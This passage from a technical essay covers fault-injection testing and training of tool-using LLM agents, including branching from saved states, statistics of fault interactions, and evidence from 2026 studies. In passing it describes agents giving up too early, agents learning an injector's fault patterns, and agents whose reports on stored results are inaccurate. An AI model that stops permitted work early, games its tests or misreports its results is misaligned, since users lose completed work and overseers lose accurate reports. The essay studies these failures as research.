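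### Why chance is inefficient

If each tool call has a 5% chance of failing and a run has 20 calls, about 640 of 1,000 runs will have at least one fault (1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%). If recovery takes three calls, about 14% of those 640 runs will have another fault during recovery (1 − 0.95³). The tester therefore pays for 1,000 runs to get about 90 in which a second fault occurs during recovery.

Those 90 runs also contain many different pairs of faults. With seven equally likely kinds of fault, the number Babu and Agrawal use, the chance that a run's first fault is a timeout and the next call returns malformed output is 0.64 × 1/7 × 0.05 × 1/7, or about 0.07%. Collecting 50 examples of this pair would take roughly 76,000 runs.

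Raising the fault rate doesn't solve the problem. At 40% per call, 78% of three-call recoveries would include another fault, but a 20-call run with no limit on faults would average eight. Only about 0.3% of these runs would contain exactly two, and after a bad outcome it would be very hard to tell which faults contributed to it.

Random injection is still useful because it can find pairs of faults that nobody thought of. If the fault rates are realistic, it also shows roughly how often two faults would coincide in use.

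### A procedure

The alternative is to make both faults happen on purpose. Suppose an agent has to upload the accounting firm's ledger and tell the accountant when it is safely stored. A test might run as follows:

1. **Inject the first fault.** The storage service accepts the ledger, but the harness withholds the confirmation and returns a timeout.
2. **Detect that recovery has begun.** The agent writes a call to list the remote folder. This call is the *trigger*, and the harness holds it without running it.
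3. **Save the state.** The harness saves the agent's conversation, the pending call, the firm's files and the storage service's records.
4. **Branch.** The tester continues from the saved state many times. In half of the branches the listing works, and in the other half it returns an error.
5. **Score every branch.** The tester counts the copies of the ledger in storage and compares that number with what the agent told the accountant.

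Injecting the first fault is already common practice. In *I-PTC* (2026), each affected task specifies a function and which call to it should fail. For example, the first request for a payment history fails and the next one succeeds, and neither the prompt nor the tool's documentation warns the agent. Kaynar and colleagues also match part of the call's arguments, so a fault can affect one particular file.

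A targeted fault fires only if the agent makes the targeted call. In Kaynar and colleagues' study, agents never made it in 118 of 2,100 runs (about 6%). In Kraishan's study, timeouts, which could hit any eligible call, fired in 99% of trials, but missing tools and renamed parameters fired in only 71% and 74%. A test that needed two such faults in one run could lose nearly half of its runs. Branching avoids most of this waste because the tester can abandon a run as soon as the first fault fails to fire, and every branch starts with the agent already making the call that the second fault will hit.

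The injector should also record what it did. In Xu's first experiment, Xu could not tell from the records whether the harness had dropped a response or only delayed it, and so had to run a second set of trials that logged a receipt for each fault. Without receipts, a run with two faults would be even harder to interpret, because the tester could not be sure that the second fault had happened.

### Telling when recovery has begun

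Some harnesses retry failed calls automatically, so recovery may begin before the error reaches the model. If the injector counts every call that reaches the tool, the next call after the fault may be one of these retries. Counting every call is fine for testing the harness, but to test the model's recovery, the injector has to count only the calls that the model writes.

Some harnesses explicitly mark the start of recovery. Babu and Agrawal's harness logs each sign of failure and the recovery action it chooses. In *AgentRewind* (2026), the agent can call a "rewind" action, which returns both its conversation and its environment to an earlier point. A tester could watch for either the log entry or the rewind call. Most agents don't mark the start of recovery and just make another tool call.

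PreFail finds the recovery path by subtracting the steps of a fault-free run, which works only if the program takes the same steps each time. But when Kraishan compared fault-free agent runs of the same task, only 63.3% of the pairs ended in the same state. If the tools behave consistently, the other 36.7% must have differed in at least one call. The true share of pairs that differed is probably higher, because two runs can reach the same state through different steps.

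In the ledger task, an agent might list the remote folder after a normal upload on one run and not on the next. The recovery path that the tester identifies then depends on which fault-free run happened to come first. Subtracting a run with the listing removes the same check after a timeout from the recovery path, while subtracting a run without it leaves the check in.

The tester can get a better answer by branching from a point just before the first fault and running the agent ten times from there with the timeout and ten times without it. If the agent lists the folder in nine of the runs with the timeout and two of the runs without it, the listing is mostly a response to the fault. About two of the nine listings would probably have happened anyway.

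Explicit first faults are a safer place to start than silent ones, because an agent may never notice a silent fault, and then there is no recovery to interrupt. A language-model judge like Kraishan's may be accurate enough to score whether an agent noticed. But if the tester used it to trigger second faults, its mistakes would put some of those faults into runs where the agent was not recovering.

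### Saving enough of the state

A saved state must include more than the files and the conversation. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) defines a test environment as *forkable* for a given number of steps if any fixed sequence of that many actions leads to the same outcomes, with the same probabilities, from the restored state as from the original.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, show how easily a saved state can fail this test. They saved 24 states of an agent benchmark whose tools fail at random, and replaced the model with a fixed script so that the agent's choices could not cause differences. The restored copies matched the saved data exactly, but what happened next differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when they failed 20% of the time.

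The mismatches arose because the original run was partway through the random sequence that decided which tool calls would fail, while each restored copy started the sequence from the beginning. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp also saved the position in the sequence, all 24 states matched.

Copies restored with the same seed agreed with one another every time, so comparing them would not have revealed the mistake. A tester who wants to inject a second fault has to compare a restored copy with the original run. The final scores were also the same in every condition, so checking only the outcome would have missed the problem too. If random failures stay on during a second-fault test, a badly restored branch may hit a third, unplanned fault. It is simpler to turn random failures off and inject only the chosen pair.

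The saved state also has to include several things that are easy to leave out: uploads still in transit, the service's list of idempotency keys, and the injector's count of calls. If the copy omits an upload in transit, that upload can't arrive late in any branch. Restoring a saved state can't undo an email that has reached a real person, so simulated services are the practical choice for these tests. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) leaves real tools with side effects out of scope.

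The calls that the second fault hits also depend on when the tester saves. *SPROUT* (2026), a system for training coding agents, saves the file system and the matching conversation once all of a turn's tool calls have finished, before the model has chosen its next action. If the tester branches there, the agent may list the folder in one branch and resend the ledger in another, so the second fault would hit different calls or none. To avoid this, the tester can save while the harness is holding the call, or save earlier and play back the recorded call in every branch.

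### What branching can and cannot control

The model can still behave differently each time it continues from a perfect copy. Shah notes that continuing from a step makes every later random choice anew, so a single continuation is weak evidence about the effect of a change. Hosted models can give different answers even when set to always choose the most likely next word. Shah found that a local model handling one request at a time with a fixed seed produced identical output each time, but few people test agents that way. The tester therefore needs several branches of each kind, including several in which recovery continues undisturbed, some of which will also fail.

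Branching a real coding agent is feasible. In *RippleCP*, Akewar and Ranjan (2026) studied how much time a saved state saves after a failure. They ran Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, on 12 programming tasks and drove pairs of branches to the same failure. One branch then resumed from a recent saved state and the other from an older one. A second-fault test would instead resume both branches from the same saved state and inject a different fault into each.

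They could not hold Codex's random choices constant, so they ran every comparison at least twice and randomised which branch went first. Randomising the order helps because a provider's service may slow down during the experiment. Saving a state took about 4.4 seconds, compared with about 100 seconds for recovering from one, so the time needed to save states should not deter anyone, but the noise in the results might. For the later of the two saved states they tested in each task, a single comparison had 15.0 seconds of noise, while the typical effect was 14.4 seconds.

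Few researchers use this method yet. Pakhomov and Nijkamp had two language models classify 41 papers about agent failures. One model found a single paper that restored a working state midway through a task and continued the same agent from it, and the other found three.

### Choosing the trigger

Three triggers seem practical, and they test different parts of a recovery.

| Trigger | How the harness detects it | What it tests | Where it can mislead |
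|---|---|---|---|
| Next call to the failed tool | Same tool name | Whether the agent stops retrying at a sensible point | The agent may have corrected its arguments, which is more than a retry |
| First call to a substitute | A list of equivalent tools, written in advance | Whether the agent has another plan, or admits that it has none | A general tool can replace many others, so the list may be incomplete |
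| First verification step | A read-only call about the result of the failed action | Whether the agent acts without knowing what happened | Agents also check results when nothing has failed |

The next call to the failed tool is the easiest sign of recovery to detect and probably the most common. Kraishan found that agents called the same tool at least three times in a row after a fault in up to 22% of trials, but rarely with identical arguments. The trigger for the second fault should therefore match the tool's name and record the arguments, so that the tester can separate blind retries from corrected ones.

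Injecting the second fault into a substitute tool takes more preparation. Chen and colleagues added five alternative tools to Bench2Robust's retail tasks, such as a search by product name that can replace a lookup of product details. In Kaynar and colleagues' test environment, an agent that can't read a file with the usual tool can often read it through the command shell, which offers 24 commands. A list of tool names wouldn't catch such reads, so it would be better to watch for any call that touches the same file or record.

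A verification step is the hardest trigger to recognise for injecting a second fault, but it may be the most revealing. The strongest models in Li's experiments relied on such a check to handle lost confirmations, and an agent loses that protection if the check fails. A tester who can test only one pair of faults could reasonably choose a lost confirmation followed by a failed check.

### Choosing the second fault

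Repeating the first fault is the simplest option, but the tester may not learn much about second faults from it. If an upload times out twice, the agent can't tell whether two things have gone wrong or one thing is taking a long time to clear. Such a test, like Kaynar and colleagues' temporary faults, measures how agents cope with a single fault that lasts. If the retry fails with a different error, such as a refusal of access after a timeout, it is clear that something new has happened, and the agent has to change its plan.

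Making the substitute tool fail as well tests whether the agent can find a third way to do the task or will admit that it can't. This is also the clearest example of what Gunawi and colleagues call a dependent pair, because the agent calls the substitute only if the first tool has failed.

A lost confirmation during recovery can do the most damage, but only if the injector lets the action run and then hides the result. Bench2Robust's six explicit faults prevent the call from running, so resending after one of its timeouts is always safe. *AgentCheck* (2026) describes an injector that changes the response to a tool call, so the action would remain in place if the tool had already run. The agent could receive the same timeout message in both cases, but only the second injector can expose a duplicated action.

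This fault makes sense only on a call that changes something, such as a resend or a substitute upload, because a read such as a folder listing has no effect to duplicate. For a verification step, the useful faults to inject are an error and an out-of-date answer.

Replaying recorded responses, as Xu did, is much cheaper than running a model each time. It works for testing a second fault that the harness handles alone, such as a crash during an automatic retry. Testing how a model would respond to the second fault requires running the model, because the recorded response was generated before that fault was injected.

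### Leaving a correct outcome possible

A second fault can easily make a task impossible, for example by blocking the only substitute for a route that the first fault blocked. Such a run is still useful if the tester counts an honest report of failure as correct. The tester should write down the best possible outcome for each pair of faults before the test begins.

| First fault | Second fault | Best outcome still available |
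|---|---|---|
| Storage company refuses the upload for good | Backup storage also refuses it | The firm keeps the local copy, and the agent reports that the ledger is not stored |
| Ledger arrives, but the confirmation gets lost | Folder listing fails | The agent resends with the same idempotency key, or reports that it does not know whether the ledger arrived |
| First upload never arrives | The resend arrives, but its confirmation gets lost | The agent checks the folder, finds one copy and reports success |
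| Ledger database stays locked | Backup copy returns a wrong total, and nothing else shows the right one | None, so the tester should drop this pair or add another source |

A tester can create the situation in the last row by accident. *SSCBench* (2026) points out that two runs can have the same fault and the same outcome although the agents had different information. A later tool call may have shown one agent the correct value before it answered, while the other agent may never have seen it. Only the first agent ignored evidence it had seen, so the tester should record what each agent could have known before answering.

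Chen and colleagues used their impossible scenario only in training because the benchmarks they built on gave no credit for recognising that a task could not be completed. Kaynar and colleagues avoid this problem by putting honest failures in a separate category. Two language-model judges agreed on Kaynar and colleagues' three categories in 94% of runs, compared with 67% when they had to assign a more detailed type of behaviour. Runs with two faults will be harder to interpret, so broad categories are probably the better choice for them.

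When a task changes something, the agent's answer isn't enough to judge the run. Xu's target system keeps its own record of every action, separate from the harness's log, so the two can differ. If a run leaves a duplicated ledger and the agent honestly apologizes, the run should be marked harmful in one column and honest in another.

Limits on steps and retries can also make success impossible. If a harness allows one retry and the second fault hits that retry, no attempts are left. Kaynar and colleagues allowed 20 steps and Kraishan 15 tool calls, and a second fault uses up some of these. Both kinds of branch should have the same number of steps remaining, enough for a competent agent to recover twice. The tester should record separately any run that reaches the limit, since the agent might have recovered with a higher one.

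### Do two faults do more harm together?

An agent will usually do worse with two faults than with one. A more interesting result is an *interaction*, in which two faults together do more harm than we would expect from each alone. Testing for an interaction requires two faults that can each happen without the other.

Suppose the agent has to upload the ledger and then email a receipt to the accountant. The first fault affects the upload and the second affects the email tool. The agent uses both tools in a normal run, so either fault can be injected without the other. This gives four conditions: no fault, only the first, only the second, and both. The success rates below are invented for illustration.

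| Condition | Success rate |
|---|---|
| No fault | 90% |
| First fault only | 72% |
| Second fault only | 75% |
| Both faults, if their effects are independent | 60% |
| Both faults, as measured | 45% |

The first fault alone lowers the agent's success rate from 90% to 72%, which is 80% of the usual rate. The second alone lowers it to 75%, or about 83% of the usual rate. If their effects are independent, the success rate with both faults should be about 60% (0.90 × 0.80 × 0.83). A true rate of 45% would mean that the second fault is more harmful when the agent is already dealing with the first.

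How many runs would it take to detect that difference? The tester estimates the 60% from three measured rates, so it is uncertain too. The usual standard is an 80% chance of detecting the effect and a 5% risk of a false alarm, which corresponds to the factor (1.96 + 0.84)². The uncertainty has two parts:

- The measured rate with both faults contributes 0.45 × 0.55 = 0.2475.
- The prediction contributes 0.60² × (0.10/0.90 + 0.28/0.72 + 0.25/0.75) = 0.30.

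Each condition then needs 2.8² × (0.2475 + 0.30) ÷ 0.15², or about 190 runs, which makes 760 runs in all. Detecting a smaller interaction takes many more runs. If the true rate with both faults were 52.5%, half as far from the prediction, the tester would need about 770 runs in each condition.

The result depends on how we define independence. If we subtract percentage points instead of multiplying, the first fault lowers the success rate by 18 points and the second by 15, so the prediction is 57%. The gap shrinks to 12 points, and the tester needs about 400 runs in each condition. Multiplying makes more sense when each fault can ruin a run in its own way, but the tester should choose a method before seeing the data. The definition of success must also stay the same in all four conditions. Counting honest reports of failure as successes only when both faults occur would hide the interaction.

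These calculations assume that the runs are independent, but 190 attempts at one task are not 190 separate pieces of evidence about agents in general. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) compares 1,085 pairs of runs, one with a wrong tool result and one without, and calculates its uncertainty by resampling whole tasks. A second-fault test should do the same, and run many tasks a few times each.

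Measuring all four conditions may take more work than removing one fault at a time from a run that failed after two, but it avoids counting the same failure twice. If the failure needed both faults, removing either one makes the run succeed, so each looks fully responsible. Shah demonstrates this with a simulated failure that needs two wrong steps. Considering one step at a time counted the failure twice, while averaging over the possible combinations assigned 0.44 to one step and 0.45 to the other.

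### When the second fault cannot happen alone

In a dependent pair of faults, the second can't be tested alone. If the agent lists the remote folder only because the upload timed out, the tester can't make that listing fail in a run without the timeout. The appropriate comparison is with a recovery that continues from the same saved state without the second fault.

This takes fewer runs. If 72% of undisturbed recoveries succeed and 45% of disturbed ones do, the tester needs about 50 unrelated runs of each kind. Pairing runs that branch from the same saved state can reduce that number further. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* analyzes its pairs with McNemar's test, which counts only the pairs whose two runs ended differently. If 32% of pairs succeed only without the second fault and 5% only with it, fewer than 40 pairs are enough. Each pair should come from a different saved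 state, since several pairs from one state would mainly show how the agent behaves in that situation.

The comparison shows how much damage the second fault does to a recovery, but not whether the same fault would have been less harmful during ordinary work. A tester could estimate that roughly by injecting the fault into another task in which the agent lists a folder as a normal step, though the two tasks would differ in other ways.

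It also covers only the recoveries that reach the trigger. Suppose that after 100 timeouts, one model lists the folder 90 times and another lists it 30 times, mostly in easy tasks. The second model may appear to cope better with a failed listing, even though it usually doesn't check the folder. To compare models fairly, the tester should report how often each one reached the trigger and its success rate across all 100 runs, with or without a second fault.

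## Should agents be trained with faults that strike during recovery?

A fault injector that tests agents can also train them. Several teams have trained agents on tool errors and generally report better recovery. But no published study seems to have compared agents trained on faults that strike during recovery with agents trained on the same number of single faults, so nobody knows yet whether agents learn anything extra from faults during recovery.

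### What training on tool errors has achieved

One method is to train a model on written examples of good recoveries. In *PALADIN*, Vuddanti, Chittiprolu and colleagues (2025) cut recorded runs at their first error and had GPT-5 write what should come next, such as a retry, a switch to another tool or an honest stop. They trained four open models on about 50,000 runs, 80% of which included failures. In tests with one injected fault per run, Llama-3.1-8B's recovery rate rose from 21.8% to 79.8%.

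Much of this gain came from a lookup during the test. After an error, the agent found the most similar of about 55 stored failures and followed the recovery listed there. Without the lookup, Llama recovered 48.6% of the time. With training alone, all four models improved by 27 to 38 percentage points but still did worse than a rival agent that lacked this training but could choose from a list of suitable recovery actions.

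It is unclear whether the gains hold for unseen faults. The recovery rates that Vuddanti and colleagues give for unseen errors match their main results to the decimal, so they may not be a separate measurement. GPT-5 also wrote the training examples, simulated the tools and graded the tests, so the agents may partly have learned to recover in ways that GPT-5 grades highly.

The other main method is reinforcement learning. In a common version called GRPO, the model attempts the same task several times, and each attempt gets a score of (reward − group average) ÷ standard deviation. Training makes attempts with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely. If every attempt earns the same reward, all the scores are zero and the model learns nothing from that task.

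Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Tool Use via Fission-GRPO*, use an agent's failed tool calls to train it in recovery. When the agent makes a wrong call, another model writes a realistic error message, and the agent makes several new attempts from that point. The reward depends on the new call's format, its match with a correct call, and its length. With the same number of training updates, Qwen3-8B reached 46.75% on a test of multi-step tool use, against 41.75% with ordinary GRPO. Fission-GRPO also beat ordinary GRPO by 2.5 to 12.2 points on five sets of tasks with different tools. The faults in this training are the agent's own wrong calls, and no outside fault interrupts the recovery.

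Bench2Robust comes closest to training on second faults. Its faults are random, so one can strike while the agent is recovering from another, and Chen and colleagues used them in both training and testing. They trained Qwen3-4B on 937 customer-service tasks for an online shop and tested it on 402 others. A completed task earned up to 1 point and an incomplete one up to 0.3, with deductions for repeating the same call. They also tried giving the agent notes on how often each tool recovers from each error and which other tools can replace it.

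| Success with injected faults | Without notes | With notes |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.1% | 36.9% |
| After training | 26.4% | 40.8% |

The notes helped more than the training did. The success rate without faults hardly changed (64.3% before training, 63.9% with training and notes). The held-out tasks had the same kinds of fault as the training tasks. Without notes, the trained model gained only 2.7 points on airline tasks and 1.5 on a general tool-use benchmark, and its gain on telephone-support tasks was small enough to be noise.

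Chen and colleagues also varied the limits on random faults, but only in the tests. The trained model with notes led the original model by 28.3 points when a tool could not fail twice in a row, and by 19.9 when it could fail three times in a row, one more than in training. The trained model therefore kept a lead when tools could fail more times in a row than in training, but this doesn't show that training on second faults was the reason.

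Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Act under Noise*, trained models with a broader range of disturbances: failed, truncated and misleading tool results, and users who were vague or changed their minds. On six sets of noisy tasks, these models scored 1.3 to 7 points higher than models trained by the same method without noise. They also report gains on clean tasks. These results don't separate the effect of tool faults from that of difficult users.

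Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRobustBench*, trained a small model on tasks with typing errors, confusingly similar tools and misleading descriptions, but no tool failures. In a test where the first tool call returned an error, the model still recovered about 27% of the accuracy that a comparable model lost. But the test gave full credit for calling the correct tool again, so the model may simply have learned to retry.

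### The case for second faults

Ordinary training gives an agent very little practice at interrupted recoveries, because a second fault rarely happens by chance while the agent is recovering from the first. If 1% of calls fail, each run has 20 calls, and each recovery takes three calls, a second fault interrupts a recovery in only about five of every 1,000 runs.

Single faults that clear at once can also teach an agent to stick with a failing plan, because it never has a reason to abandon the plan if the first retry always works. When Vuddanti and colleagues trained agents on injected failures without the written recoveries, the agents similarly learned to retry once and missed the point at which they should change their plan or tool. The paper gives no figures for this comparison.

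One lasting fault, such as a blocked tool in Bench2Robust, can also break that habit, because it is enough to teach an agent to switch. The stronger argument for second faults is that they teach an agent what to do when its backup plan fails. An agent whose substitutes always work in training may trust them too much, and one whose checks always succeed may never learn what to do when it can't find out whether the ledger arrived.

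The fault that strikes during recovery should probably be of a different type from the first. *When to Intervene?* (2026) examines agents that recovered from more than one error in a run. When both errors were of the same type, the later recovery took no more steps than the earlier one in 79.4% of pairs of recoveries, compared with 63.5% of all pairs. There was limited evidence that recovering from one type of error helps with another. These agents were not learning through training, but the result is a reason to doubt that practice with repeated timeouts would prepare an agent for a timeout followed by a refusal of access.

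### Fewer successes to learn from

Reinforcement learning needs some successful attempts, and adding faults makes them rarer. Suppose an agent completes a task 20% of the time after one fault and 5% of the time after two, and makes eight attempts at each task. All eight attempts will fail on about 17% of tasks with one fault (0.8⁸) and 66% of tasks with two (0.95⁸). If the agent is rewarded only for completing the task, it learns nothing when all eight attempts fail.

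*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) provides some evidence for this worry. In the experiment, a small model was trained to plan trips while a random share of its tool calls returned an error. On tests without these errors, the model did about as well as usual if up to 5% of calls had failed in training, but clearly worse at 10%. The paper attributes the drop to a shortage of successful runs. Training only on hard tasks had a similar effect. The success rate was 25.9%, compared with 49.9% after training on a mixture of easy, medium and hard tasks. The models trained with errors were tested only without them, so the results don't show whether the model trained at 10% had become better at recovering.

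In Bench2Robust's training, 40% of calls could fail without measurable harm on clean tasks, so a failure rate of 10% isn't a general limit. As precautions, Chen and colleagues kept half of the attempts at each task free of faults and raised the maximum number of random faults from two to five as training progressed. Partial credit also helped, because without it every attempt at 38% of the training tasks received the same reward.

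Chen, Cai and colleagues also mix clean and noisy attempts, with at most half of them noisy. They add more noise only when the model's success rate with noise is within five percentage points of its clean rate. They also score the two kinds of attempt separately. When noise makes success rarer, this increases the reward for succeeding despite it and reduces the penalty for failing. Suppose six of eight clean attempts succeed and two of eight noisy ones do. If we score all 16 together, every success gets +1 and every failure −1. If we score them separately, a noisy success gets +1.73 and a noisy failure −0.58.

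Steps taken after a failure can also mislead the learner. *OpenSearch-VL* (2026) argues that an early tool error can make the rest of a run incoherent, and its training method ignores the steps that follow a fatal failure. *CLEANER* (2026) removes errors from runs before the model learns from those runs. It reports average gains of 3 to 6 points in mathematics, science and programming, and matches leading methods in a third of the training steps.

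These methods make sense if errors are just noise, but an agent can't learn how to recover from errors by training on runs that contain none. A compromise would be to train on the steps after a second fault if the agent eventually recovers or stops and honestly reports the failure, and to ignore those steps otherwise.

### Overcaution and the injector's habits

An agent that meets many impossible tasks may learn to give up too soon. In Bench2Robust, the share of runs that the agent handed to a human rose from 23.7% to 33.3% after impossible tasks were added to training. This figure doesn't measure how many of the handovers were mistakes. Chen and colleagues gave no reward for stopping, because they feared it would encourage agents to stop early, and they ended training if handovers stayed too high. As a result, they can't show that the agent learned when stopping is right. A better reward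 would probably count an honest stop as a success when the task can't be completed and penalise it when it can.

Training can also make an agent too persistent. Without a penalty for drifting too far from the original model, Bench2Robust's training collapsed within 25 to 30 rounds as the agent increasingly repeated itself. Chen and colleagues therefore also gave no reward for a run with four identical calls, and reduced the reward for runs of more than 12 turns. A length penalty needs care when a run has two faults, because it also applies to extra turns that the injector made necessary. Under their rule, a successful run of 20 turns earns only 0.84 (1 − 0.02 × 8).

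Agents may also learn the injector's rules. Because Bench2Robust injects at most two random failures in a row, an agent could learn to try everything three times. It could also learn to treat resending after a timeout as always safe, and then store the accounting firm's ledger twice.

Zhou and colleagues borrow a remedy from robotics, *domain randomisation*, which varies the training conditions so widely that real ones are unlikely to fall outside them. For second faults, the injector could vary the kind of fault, its length, and whether the action takes effect before the error appears. Testing with a different injector would then show whether the agent had learned to recover or had only learned the first injector's rules.

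### The experiment that would decide the matter

The experiment would train copies of the same model on the same tasks, with the same reward, kinds of fault and total amount of training. It would mainly compare the first two groups below, which differ only in when the extra fault strikes.

| Training group | Faults in each faulty run |
|---|---|
| During recovery | Two, with the second before the agent has recovered from the first |
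| After recovery | The same two, with the second after the agent has returned to ordinary work |
| Separate runs | One, with twice as many faulty runs |

The third group would show whether agents learn more from two faults in one run than from the same number of faults spread over more runs. But it would have fewer clean runs, so a difference between it and the other groups would be harder to interpret.

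The "after recovery" group needs slightly more faulty runs for the first two groups to receive the same number of faults, because an agent that never recovers from its first fault never reaches the second. Zhang and colleagues matched the number of updates and the compute used for each one. Interrupted recoveries would probably be longer in this experiment, so it should also equalize the total amount of text that each group generates.

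All groups would then take the same three tests:

- **Clean tasks**, to see whether the extra faults had harmed ordinary performance or made the agent stop too soon.
- **Single faults**, both temporary and lasting, to see whether it still retries and switches sensibly.
- **Unseen double faults**, with new tools, new combinations of faults and an injector that follows different rules.

The tests should count duplicated actions and invented answers as well as completed tasks. They should also run without a lookup or notes, because either could hide what the model itself had learned.

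Each group would need more than one training run, because two runs of the same method can give different results. Chen and colleagues trained each model only once. If success rates typically varied by two points between runs, reliably detecting a three-point difference between groups would take about seven runs per group (2 × 2.8² × 2² ÷ 3²), and a five-point difference would take about three.

If the "during recovery" group did better than the "after recovery" group on unseen double faults and no worse on the other tests, developers would have good reason to train agents this way. If the two groups did equally well, the timing of the extra faults would not matter much, and developers could use simpler random injection. A gain that appeared only with the training injector would suggest that the agents had learned that injector's fault patterns.
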